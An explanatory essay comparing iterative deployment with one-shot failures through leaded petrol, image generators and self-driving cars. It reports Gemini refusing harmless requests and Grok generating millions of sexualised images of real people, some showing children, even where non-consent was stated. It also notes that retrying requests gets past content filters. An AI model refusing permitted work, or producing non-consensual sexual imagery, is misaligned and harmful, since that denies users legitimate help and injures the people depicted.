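# Iterative deployment and one-shot success in safety-relevant technologies

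## When a technology can be improved by trial and error

Iterative deployment means releasing a technology in successive versions and using what goes wrong in real use to correct the next one. Most software develops this way, and bridges, boilers and passenger aircraft did too, though more slowly. In a one-shot problem, a sufficiently bad failure removes the chance to try again, as when a space probe crashes on the planet where it was meant to land. The difference matters for safety because releasing early and watching closely is usually the fastest way to learn when failures are recoverable, but in a one-shot problem it may lead to a failure that leaves no chance to use what was learned.

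### The loop and its conditions

To improve a technology by trial and error, a developer releases a version, observes a failure, finds the cause, corrects the design and releases again. For example, a phone app might crash whenever a user's name contains an accent. Crash reports arrive within hours, an engineer reproduces the crash, and a corrected version goes out the next day, without anyone having foreseen the problem. If the correction makes things worse, the developer can return to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. In the AI safety essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth calls this process the core loop of most technical fields and grants that people are good at it.

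The loop depends on five conditions, which are easy to overlook in a case like the app because all of them hold:

1. The failure is survivable, so that somebody is left to make the correction.
2. Somebody notices it.
3. Somebody can find its cause.
4. The correction arrives before the failure does much more harm.
5. The lesson transfers, meaning that what people learned from one version or setting still holds in the next.

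Trial and error stops working if even one of its conditions isn't met. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They remove the messages, and the software keeps failing. The failures are still survivable and an engineer could still fix them, but nobody knows about them.

People can also miss a problem without any such incentive. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody designs a cheap fusion generator for the home, and it passes every test for a generator, but nobody asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Testing reveals failures that occur during the tests, but it gives little help in finding a danger that nobody has thought to check for.

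### Leaded petrol

The trial-and-error loop failed for about half a century with leaded petrol, which went on sale in the United States in 1923. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, gives the fullest account of how this happened. Herbert Needleman was also a party to the dispute, because his research helped to establish the harm. General Motors had a new high-performance engine that "knocked" because the fuel ignited too early. The company's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking.

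The danger of leaded petrol to factory workers became clear within months of the start of industrial production. In October 1924 five men at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of one another, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. Newspapers ran photographs of workers in straitjackets, and New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol.

The public breathed much smaller doses, and evidence of harm from these was far harder to see. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would probably fail to recognise a mild case of poisoning by inhaled lead. Laboratory tests could not have helped them much either. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018), no instrument before the 1940s could measure lead in small enough quantities.

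In May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference on the safety of leaded gasoline. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. Because none had appeared, he was ready to call the fuel safe. His inference would be reasonable only if the poison's effects appeared within that time.

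A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might lead to chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service never did the long-term research the committee had asked for. For the next 40 years, Needleman and Gee write, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and paid for every study of the additive.

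Researchers usually look for a cause by comparing exposed people with unexposed people, but fewer and fewer people were unexposed to lead. Robert Kehoe, the industry's most prominent toxicologist, compared workers who handled the additive with men in other jobs at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and could do little harm. When critics objected to his control group, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead there too, and took this as confirmation.

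The geochemist Clair Patterson undid the argument. He had been dating the Earth from its minerals, and stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He and his colleagues traced the lead to human activity and showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much of it as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe's control groups had therefore been exposed to lead too. Patterson published in 1965, and Needleman's study followed in 1979. Needleman measured the lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and found that higher lead was associated with lower IQ.

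By then the correction had begun, partly for a reason unrelated to health. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, describe drafting the first health-based limit on lead in petrol, which the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in December 1973. The manufacturers challenged it in court and lost on appeal. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which American car makers were fitting to new models by 1975 to control other pollutants, so those cars needed unleaded fuel regardless of how the courts ruled on the risk to children's health.

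The correction worked quickly once it began. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead added to American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Many other countries took much longer to act. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and Algeria, the last of them, stopped only in July 2021.

Wentworth uses the case as an example of a harm that no laboratory test could have revealed, since the test would have had to run for decades and at large scale. That is right about the test, but it understates the responsibility of the people involved. Henderson predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed. Alcohol blends were a known alternative, and Midgley had promoted one himself in 1921. The harm was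 hard to notice because it developed slowly, but the 40-year delay also owed a good deal to who was paying for the research.

The British writer David Collingridge described a more general difficulty, which he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, a society could easily change course but knows too little to say how. By the time it knows, the technology has owners and customers who resist the change and infrastructure that makes it harder. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that this tension is much worse for some risks than for others, and that societies have tended to do better when they understand how the harm occurs, even if the technology is new.

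Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that stay easy to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objects that this is also expensive. Somebody has to pay for monitoring, errors and the time that correction takes, and those costs are hard to estimate in advance. In the case of leaded petrol, public agencies declined to fund the monitoring, and the errors harmed the public.

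### What is at stake in a failure

"Stakes" here means how severe a failure is, how many people it affects, whether they agreed to the risk, and whether anyone can undo the harm. These factors vary independently, and leaded petrol shows why looking at severity alone is a mistake.

Needleman's 1979 study put the loss from childhood lead exposure at about five IQ points, which the lead industry dismissed as small. It may be small for one child, but it matters more across a whole population. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 15. If the average drops to 95, the share of people below 70 rises from about 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3% to about 1%.

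McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre when they were small children. In 2015, that level called for clinical attention. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person, and 5.9 per person for those born between 1966 and 1970. These figures are uncertain. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier levels from petrol consumption, and they took the effect on IQ from other studies. The blood levels also reflect lead from paint and other sources, although petrol was the dominant one.

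Children who live beside a busy road have not agreed to the risk from its air and cannot avoid breathing it, unlike a test pilot, who knows the risk and can refuse to fly. This is a reason to accept less risk on the children's behalf, even when the expected injury is the same.

Ending an exposure does not always reverse the damage it caused. The University of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair* describes an analysis of hair from 48 people, some of it from family scrapbooks a century old. Lead fell from as much as 100 parts per million to 10 by 1990, and to less than 1 in 2024. The sample is small, and petrol rules cannot explain the whole decline because most of Utah's smelters had closed by the 1970s, but the exposure clearly went away. Most of the injury remained, because the effects of childhood lead are, according to Needleman and Gee, largely permanent and untreatable.

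Whether a failure is recoverable also depends on who is affected. A company whose product fails can make another one, and if the failure destroys the company, its competitors can still learn from the accident report. When a failure kills someone, the industry may well recover and even improve, but the people who benefit from the lesson are not the ones who died. If a failure kills everyone or permanently removes people's ability to correct their course, nobody is left to learn from it.

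### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt carries a chance q of irrecoverable failure, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of surviving one attempt is 1 − q. Surviving two means surviving the first and then the second, which gives (1 − q) × (1 − q), and surviving n attempts in a row has the probability

(1 − q)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of getting through 100 attempts without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It falls below 50% at the 69th attempt, so a risk that looks tolerable on a single attempt can make failure more likely than not over many.

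| Chance of irrecoverable failure per attempt | Survive 10 attempts | Survive 100 attempts | Survive 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Now suppose that a failure has the same 1% chance per attempt but is recoverable. The developer can learn from each failure and improve the design before the next attempt. If each improvement halves the failure rate, the first failure takes 100 attempts on average, the second another 200 and the third another 400. After about 700 attempts, the failure rate is down to 0.125%. Progress continues but slows as the technology gets safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from. If a failure is irrecoverable, the developer has no later attempt in which to apply what it taught.

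The formula also shows that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why risky civilian technologies such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite close calls, and whether the country had been lucky or had protected itself deliberately. The absence of a catastrophe cannot settle that question, because a risky technology can have the same record as a safe one. At a 1% risk per attempt, more than a third of all runs of 100 attempts end without an accident.

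The assumption that q stays fixed is the most open to challenge. Developers may learn from smaller failures and from near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. If what they learn halves the risk after every tenth attempt, starting from 1%, the chance of surviving the whole series stays above about 82%, however long it is. Learning can therefore limit the total risk from a long series of dangerous attempts, if it starts early and the lessons from small failures also apply to the large one.

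### A range with two ends

"Iterative" and "one-shot" are best understood as the ends of a range. Wentworth's essay divides worlds into those where the design loop works and those where it fails. A commenter objected to this division and proposed a continuous spectrum, with a threshold above which people survive. Wentworth was unpersuaded about AI, where he expects the loop to fail at the decisive point, but the spectrum seems clearly better as a description of technologies in general.

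How far a technology can be improved by trial and error depends largely on how fast its harms become visible and how fast it spreads. A crash caused by an app update can show up within hours, before most users have installed the new version. The effects of leaded petrol took decades to become visible, and by 1950, Mielke writes, the additive was in nearly all petrol. A staged release, which widens access step by step with a check before each step, helps only if the harm appears between one step and the next. Leaded petrol in effect passed such a check at 27 months.

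A single project can include both problems that suit trial and error and problems that don't. Leaded petrol killed factory workers within months, but its harm to the public took half a century to establish, and its makers learned very little about the second hazard from the first. Engineers can fire a rocket motor on a test stand as often as their budget allows, but the probe it carries gets only one landing. That landing is a critical try, an attempt whose failure would be irrecoverable whatever the team had learned from earlier, smaller attempts. Before the landing, the team can shift as much of the difficulty as possible to parts where failures are recoverable. The rest has to work the first time, and the team can prepare for it only through rehearsals that may not resemble the actual landing.

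## Image generation

An image generator is an AI model that turns a written description into a picture. Some of its failures only spoil the picture. If a hand has six fingers, the user sees the fault at once, discards the image and tries again. Other failures harm someone else, such as when the model complies with a user's request to undress a stranger in her holiday photograph. The user may be happy with the result and so have no reason to discard it.

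### Why an unreliable model is already useful

Suppose that 30% of a model's images are usable and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 0.7, and four in a row fail with probability 0.7^4, or about 24%. The chance of getting at least one usable image from four attempts is therefore

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%

The calculation resembles the one for surviving a series of dangerous attempts, in which a single failure ended the series. In image generation, however, the user needs only one success and loses a few seconds with each failure.

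| Share of images that are usable | At least one usable in 4 attempts | In 8 attempts | In 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

DALL·E 2, the image generator OpenAI released in 2022, let users choose from several images for each prompt. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), each prompt returned four images, and $15 bought 115 prompts, or about 460 images. If 30% were usable, each usable image cost about 11 cents. Self-driving cars don't allow this kind of selection, because a passenger can't discard a trip that ends in a crash.

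Attempts at the same prompt are not really independent, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 still has a few problems with concepts* describes early tests in which the model arranged cubes wrongly when asked to put a red one on a blue one. If a model cannot do what a prompt asks, more attempts will not help. Suppose that it succeeds 60% of the time on half of all prompts and never on the other half. Its average is still 30%, but four attempts now give a usable image for only 49% of prompts. Users partly got round this by rewording their requests. One early tester, Benjamin Hilton, reported that he often needed many versions of a prompt to get a good result.

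Later models improved. In October 2023, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) reported better image quality than DALL·E 2 and closer matches to the request. By April 2026, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described a model that could render dense text and search the web before producing a picture. These are OpenAI's own descriptions rather than scores on a common test, so they indicate the direction of change but not its size.

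Early users had made 3 million images with DALL·E 2 by mid-May 2022. Users were making over 2 million images a day by late September and over 4 million a day by November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). OpenAI gave far more people access over those months, so the growth is better evidence that an imperfect model was useful than that the model was improving.

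### DALL·E 2's staged release

OpenAI worried that people would use DALL·E 2 to make deceptive, violent or sexual images, and it widened access in steps. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data before anyone outside had access. Its 2022 posts, including *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, describe the later steps.

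| Date in 2022 | Who gained access | Main safeguards and changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | Filtered training data; a request not to share realistic faces |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist | Better text filters; improved automatic detection of violations |
| 20 July | 1 million people from the waitlist, over several weeks | No uploads of realistic faces; no likenesses of public figures; more accurate filters |
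| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | Stronger filters against sexual and violent content; new ways to detect misuse |
| 3 November | Developers building their own apps | Earlier tests with several customers |

The rules on faces changed most often. At first OpenAI asked testers not to share realistic faces. During the closed test, it began to let them share realistic faces of people who did not exist, after adding two safeguards. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* reports that the system now rejected attempts to depict any public figure, where it had previously blocked only politicians, and stopped users from uploading a face to generate similar ones. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the rules at the July beta also banned pictures of ballot boxes and protests.

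In September, after requests from users, OpenAI allowed face uploads again, saying it had built new techniques to detect and respond to misuse. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) mentions a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL·E to help patients visualise the results of an operation. OpenAI had started with a strict rule, learned how it limited legitimate users and then relaxed it. Because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could have restored the rule for everyone if the new safeguards had failed.

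How well the safeguards worked is harder to judge. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI's system or its users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of images downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images made by then, that would mean fewer than 1,500 flagged images and at most about 450 confirmed violations.

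The rate is reassuring, but it leaves out violations that nobody flagged. It also came from a small group of people, most of them chosen by OpenAI, who stood to lose their access. There was no guarantee that a million strangers would behave as well, and letting them in gradually was the way to find out without much risk.

A staged release cannot control what competitors do after seeing the product. In a document on DALL·E 2's risks, quoted in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI warned that even a harmless preview could motivate others to invest in similar technology. OpenAI could withdraw its model, but competitors would still know that such a model was possible.

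### Gemini's pictures of people

A user who asks for a single picture cannot tell whether the model is biased. There is nothing wrong with one picture of a chief executive as a white man, but the model is biased if nearly every chief executive it depicts is a white man. Developers have to look across many images to detect this.

Early users of OpenAI's DALL·E 2 flagged biased images, and before the July beta the company added a correction for prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that in OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

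Google tried to correct the same bias and introduced a new fault. In February 2024 it added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, and about three weeks later it paused the generation of all images of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) describes an outcry, joined by Elon Musk, over images that misrepresented the race of historical figures.

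Google published its explanation the next day. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, including some prompts that name a country and a century but don't mention race. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

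Trial and error worked well for this failure because users noticed it within weeks and Google could switch the feature off everywhere while it looked for a remedy. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the company brought back images of people later that year with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying customers who used it in English. Dave Citron, a senior director of product management at Google, said in a statement quoted by Quartz that the company had improved its test sets and its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. NBC Los Angeles reported that the new version still would not generate photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors.

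Raghavan said he couldn't promise an end to embarrassing or offensive images, only that Google would act whenever it found a problem. That promise is reasonable for inaccurate pictures of historical figures, but it helps much less when a model has already generated a fake nude image of a real person.

### Grok's sexualised images

On 29 December 2025 the social network X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People typed short requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to a report carried by LexisNexis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

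The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, analysed a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that an estimated 23,000 of those showed children.

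Chance hardly affects the 65%, because the sample is so large. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 sampled images, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. The analysis's definition of "sexualised" is a larger source of uncertainty. Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so the 3 million is not a count of abusive images or of victims. Still, if only one in ten of the images lacked consent, that would be 300,000 non-consensual images in 11 days.

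X first responded by warning users in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. It restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. After these limits, Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress real people, and Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

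The first restriction came after 11 days, which is extremely fast compared with the half-century it took to deal with leaded petrol. But CCDH estimated that Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualised images a day, so even a short delay allowed a great deal of harm. OpenAI had blocked face uploads before it opened DALL·E 2 to a million people and relaxed the rule later, whereas X let users edit real photographs first and restricted this after the outcry. The danger was foreseeable, since OpenAI had designed its rules on faces around it more than three years earlier.

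Regulators moved more slowly than X. Several countries banned Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

By mid-October Ofcom had gathered its evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X made its moderation decisions. It had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, X can respond before the final decision. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had added further limits. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that these stop British users of the Grok app from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic content.

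### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback affects only the images a model produces afterwards. Once Grok has posted an image, other people can save, crop and share it, and each copy has to be removed separately. Removing the copies does not make people forget the image, and those who saw it may include the subject's colleagues or classmates. The subject did not choose to use the product, and she gains nothing from the improved version.

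A real person shown in a generated sexual image may not know that it exists. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Legal 500, 2026), an article by a law firm, points out that it is hard to find out without uploading one's own picture to a reverse image search. The user who requested the image sees it first and usually has no wish to report it, whereas a user who gets a picture of a hand with six fingers wants the fault corrected.

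Repeated attempts also help abusers. If a filter stops 90% of forbidden requests, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. A 90% success rate is therefore poor for a filter, even though it would please a designer generating pictures. Closing accounts helps because it ends the attempts early.

Another remedy is to use several filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* safety documentation describes one check that can block a request before it reaches the image model, and another that examines the text, any uploaded picture and the finished image. Two filters that each miss 10% of forbidden requests would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. In practice they probably tend to miss the same kinds of requests, so the real figure would be higher.

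### Open weights

All these corrections depend on the developer still controlling the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model without the developer. Stability AI openly released the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The following month, Silicon Republic reported that the model had also leaked on the message board 4chan and that people had used it to make pornographic images, including nudes of celebrities.

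OpenAI could close an account, or tighten a filter or block face uploads for all users at once. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one, remove any filter that came with it and train it further on pictures of a particular person. The developer doesn't see what users make, so it also loses the main way of learning what went wrong. It can still release the model in stages, for example by first giving the weights to a few trusted researchers, but it can't undo publishing them.

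Open release lets outsiders study a model closely, adapt it for purposes the developer never considered and keep using it if the company changes its terms or closes. It also makes them less dependent on one company's judgement. Even a company with full control of its model may use that control late or incompletely, as happened with Grok. These are good arguments for publishing models whose worst failures are ugly pictures, but they are weaker for models that can produce convincing sexual images of real people, because the people who bear that risk are mostly not the ones who benefit from the openness.

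### The law in December 2026

The main American law on intimate images published without consent, the Take It Down Act, deals with images after somebody has shared them or threatened to. Since 19 May 2025, it has been a federal crime under the Act to knowingly publish such images, whether real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this duty, can seek up to $53,088 per violation, IBTimes UK reported.

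The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites as soon as the duty took effect, according to Newsroom America. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could report platforms that missed the deadline.

The Act gives victims a quick remedy on the platforms it covers, but somebody has to find the image before the 48-hour removal period can start. The duty to remove identical copies may not cover slightly altered ones, and some websites are beyond the reach of American law. At the average rate CCDH estimated, Grok could produce more than half a million new sexualised images in 48 hours.

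Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The wording covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban applies to selling and using such systems, and providers must build in adequate safeguards before putting a system on the EU market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). In a Romanian news report, *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explains the ban by saying that removing content after the harm is done is not nearly enough, and neither is labelling it.

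Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce it, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can also complain to these authorities or go to court. It is too early to know how well this will work. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the wording leaves it unclear whether the ban covers some images. For example, a picture that puts a real woman in a bikini, as many Grok users requested, may show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity.

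A ban on tools can also be too broad. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) condemns the apps and Grok's part in spreading such images, but argues that the law is so badly drafted that xAI is right. A state that wants to prevent the harm has to define it precisely enough to avoid restricting lawful images, which is harder than ordering a platform to remove a particular image.

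Enforcement will also have to reach beyond the companies that make the models. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. According to the law firm's article, such apps had been downloaded 483 million times by April 2026. A company that runs its own model can comply by adding a filter, but a developer can't add one to copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. In that case, the authorities can act only against those who use the model or distribute apps built on it.

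## Self-driving cars: how much driving it takes to show that they are safe

A self-driving car has to get nearly every mile right, because nobody can discard a bad mile as they would a bad image. If a car handles 99.99% of miles correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of driving 10,000 miles without an error is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Waymo, a robotaxi company, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At one error per 10,000 miles, its fleet would make about 400 errors a week.

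Most errors a self-driving car makes might be harmless, such as stopping too far from the kerb. The most serious ones are hard to measure because they are rare. Human drivers in the United States travel about 92 million miles for every road death, so a developer needs an enormous amount of driving to show that its cars kill fewer people. Much of that driving has to take place among people who never agreed to be part of the test.

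### From a demonstration to a product

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*), he recalled that an early Waymo car drove him around Palo Alto perfectly in about 2014. He thought then that the product was very close to ready, but Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020.

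Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". Success 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% is the third, and each takes about the same amount of work. On this view, a team with a 90% demonstration has done only a fifth of the work needed to reach 99.999%. Karpathy guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. This is an engineer's impression rather than a measurement, but it explains why good demonstrations have so often led people to expect a product too soon.

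Even if each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes the same amount of work, engineers then need ten times as much driving to see the same number of errors. A bigger fleet or a good simulator can supply the extra miles, but a small developer may have neither.

In the same interview, Karpathy said that self-driving was nowhere near finished, because the fleets were small and uneconomical and relied on remote staff more than people might expect. He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Remote help matters for interpreting crash statistics because they measure the whole service, including the staff who advise cars in unclear situations.

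### The zero-failure bound

As with any series of independent attempts, a car gets through n miles without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of a failure on each mile. To show with confidence C that the true rate is below p, the car has to drive so far that a clean record would have a probability of only 1 − C if the rate really were p:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − C), and therefore

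n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the required distance is about 3/p miles. To show that something happens less than once in a million miles, a car has to drive 3 million miles without it happening. An error-free 20-mile demonstration rules out only error rates above about 14% per mile, or one error every seven miles.

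*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, applies the formula to road deaths. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would achieve a clean record of that length only 5% of the time. This does not mean that cars with such a record have a 95% chance of being as safe as people. The test is also hard to pass for cars that are safer than human drivers. If their death rate were 20% below the human one, 275 million miles would still bring 2.4 deaths on average, with only a 9% chance of none. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

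Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far cars would have to drive if some failures occurred. The last row of the table gives the distance needed for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the driving should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
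| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were fixed and exactly known. Police records miss many injuries and crashes, and deaths per 100 million miles of human driving fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved.

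The table suggests that safety could be tested with less driving by counting crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a few days after the RAND report appeared. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving. Counting crashes works if self-driving cars have roughly the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as people do. A car that never had a minor crash but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while driving fast would have a low crash count despite a high rate of deaths.

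### Why a software update partly resets the count

The bound assumes that p never changes, but developers keep changing the software. If an update introduces a new fault, the miles driven before the update provide no evidence about that fault. They still provide evidence about everything the update didn't change, so the count doesn't restart from zero. But the mileage can't show how much of the earlier evidence transfers to the new version.

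If the mileage count restarted with each release, the bound would be almost impossible to meet. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and Waymo had reached 271.3 million by the end of June, about 50 million more. If a single release had driven all of those 50 million miles without a death, its record would rule out only death rates above about 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

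The safety engineer Philip Koopman made a similar point in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. He calculated that Waymo, at 50,000 rides a week, would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver, and he described its statements that it was already saving lives as hype. Waymo has since grown enough to drive the 300 million miles he asked for in less than a year and a half. His other objection still applies. Even the 20-year figure, he wrote, depended on the unrealistic assumption that software updates never create new defects.

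### Deploying before the evidence is in

A developer would like to prove that its cars are safe before they drive on public roads, but much of the proof can come only from driving there. Using trained test drivers reduces the danger, but the safety record then reflects the drivers' skill as well as the car's. Simulators and test tracks also help. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

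Waymo also relies on a safety case before each release. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Kalra and Paddock supported using methods besides road testing, but thought that it might still be impossible to establish safety before public use. They recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as they learned more, because regulations for such a fast-changing technology "cannot take a one-shot approach".

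Koopman argues that bootstrapping doesn't provide the assurance its supporters hope for, and that testing for safety without a driver is itself unsafe. In bootstrapping, a developer starts with a few cars, treats their incident-free miles as evidence that the cars are safe, uses that evidence to justify a larger fleet, and repeats the process. By the zero-failure bound, 10 million miles without a death rule out only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. At that rate, the next 20 million miles would bring about six deaths, and the developer would learn of the danger from those deaths. A staged release would still limit how many people such cars could hurt before somebody noticed.

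Waiting also means more deaths in ordinary crashes. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra, who also co-wrote the mileage study, and David Groves model two scenarios. In one, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

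Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Releasing cars early saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the full report compared releasing cars when they are 10% better than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% better.

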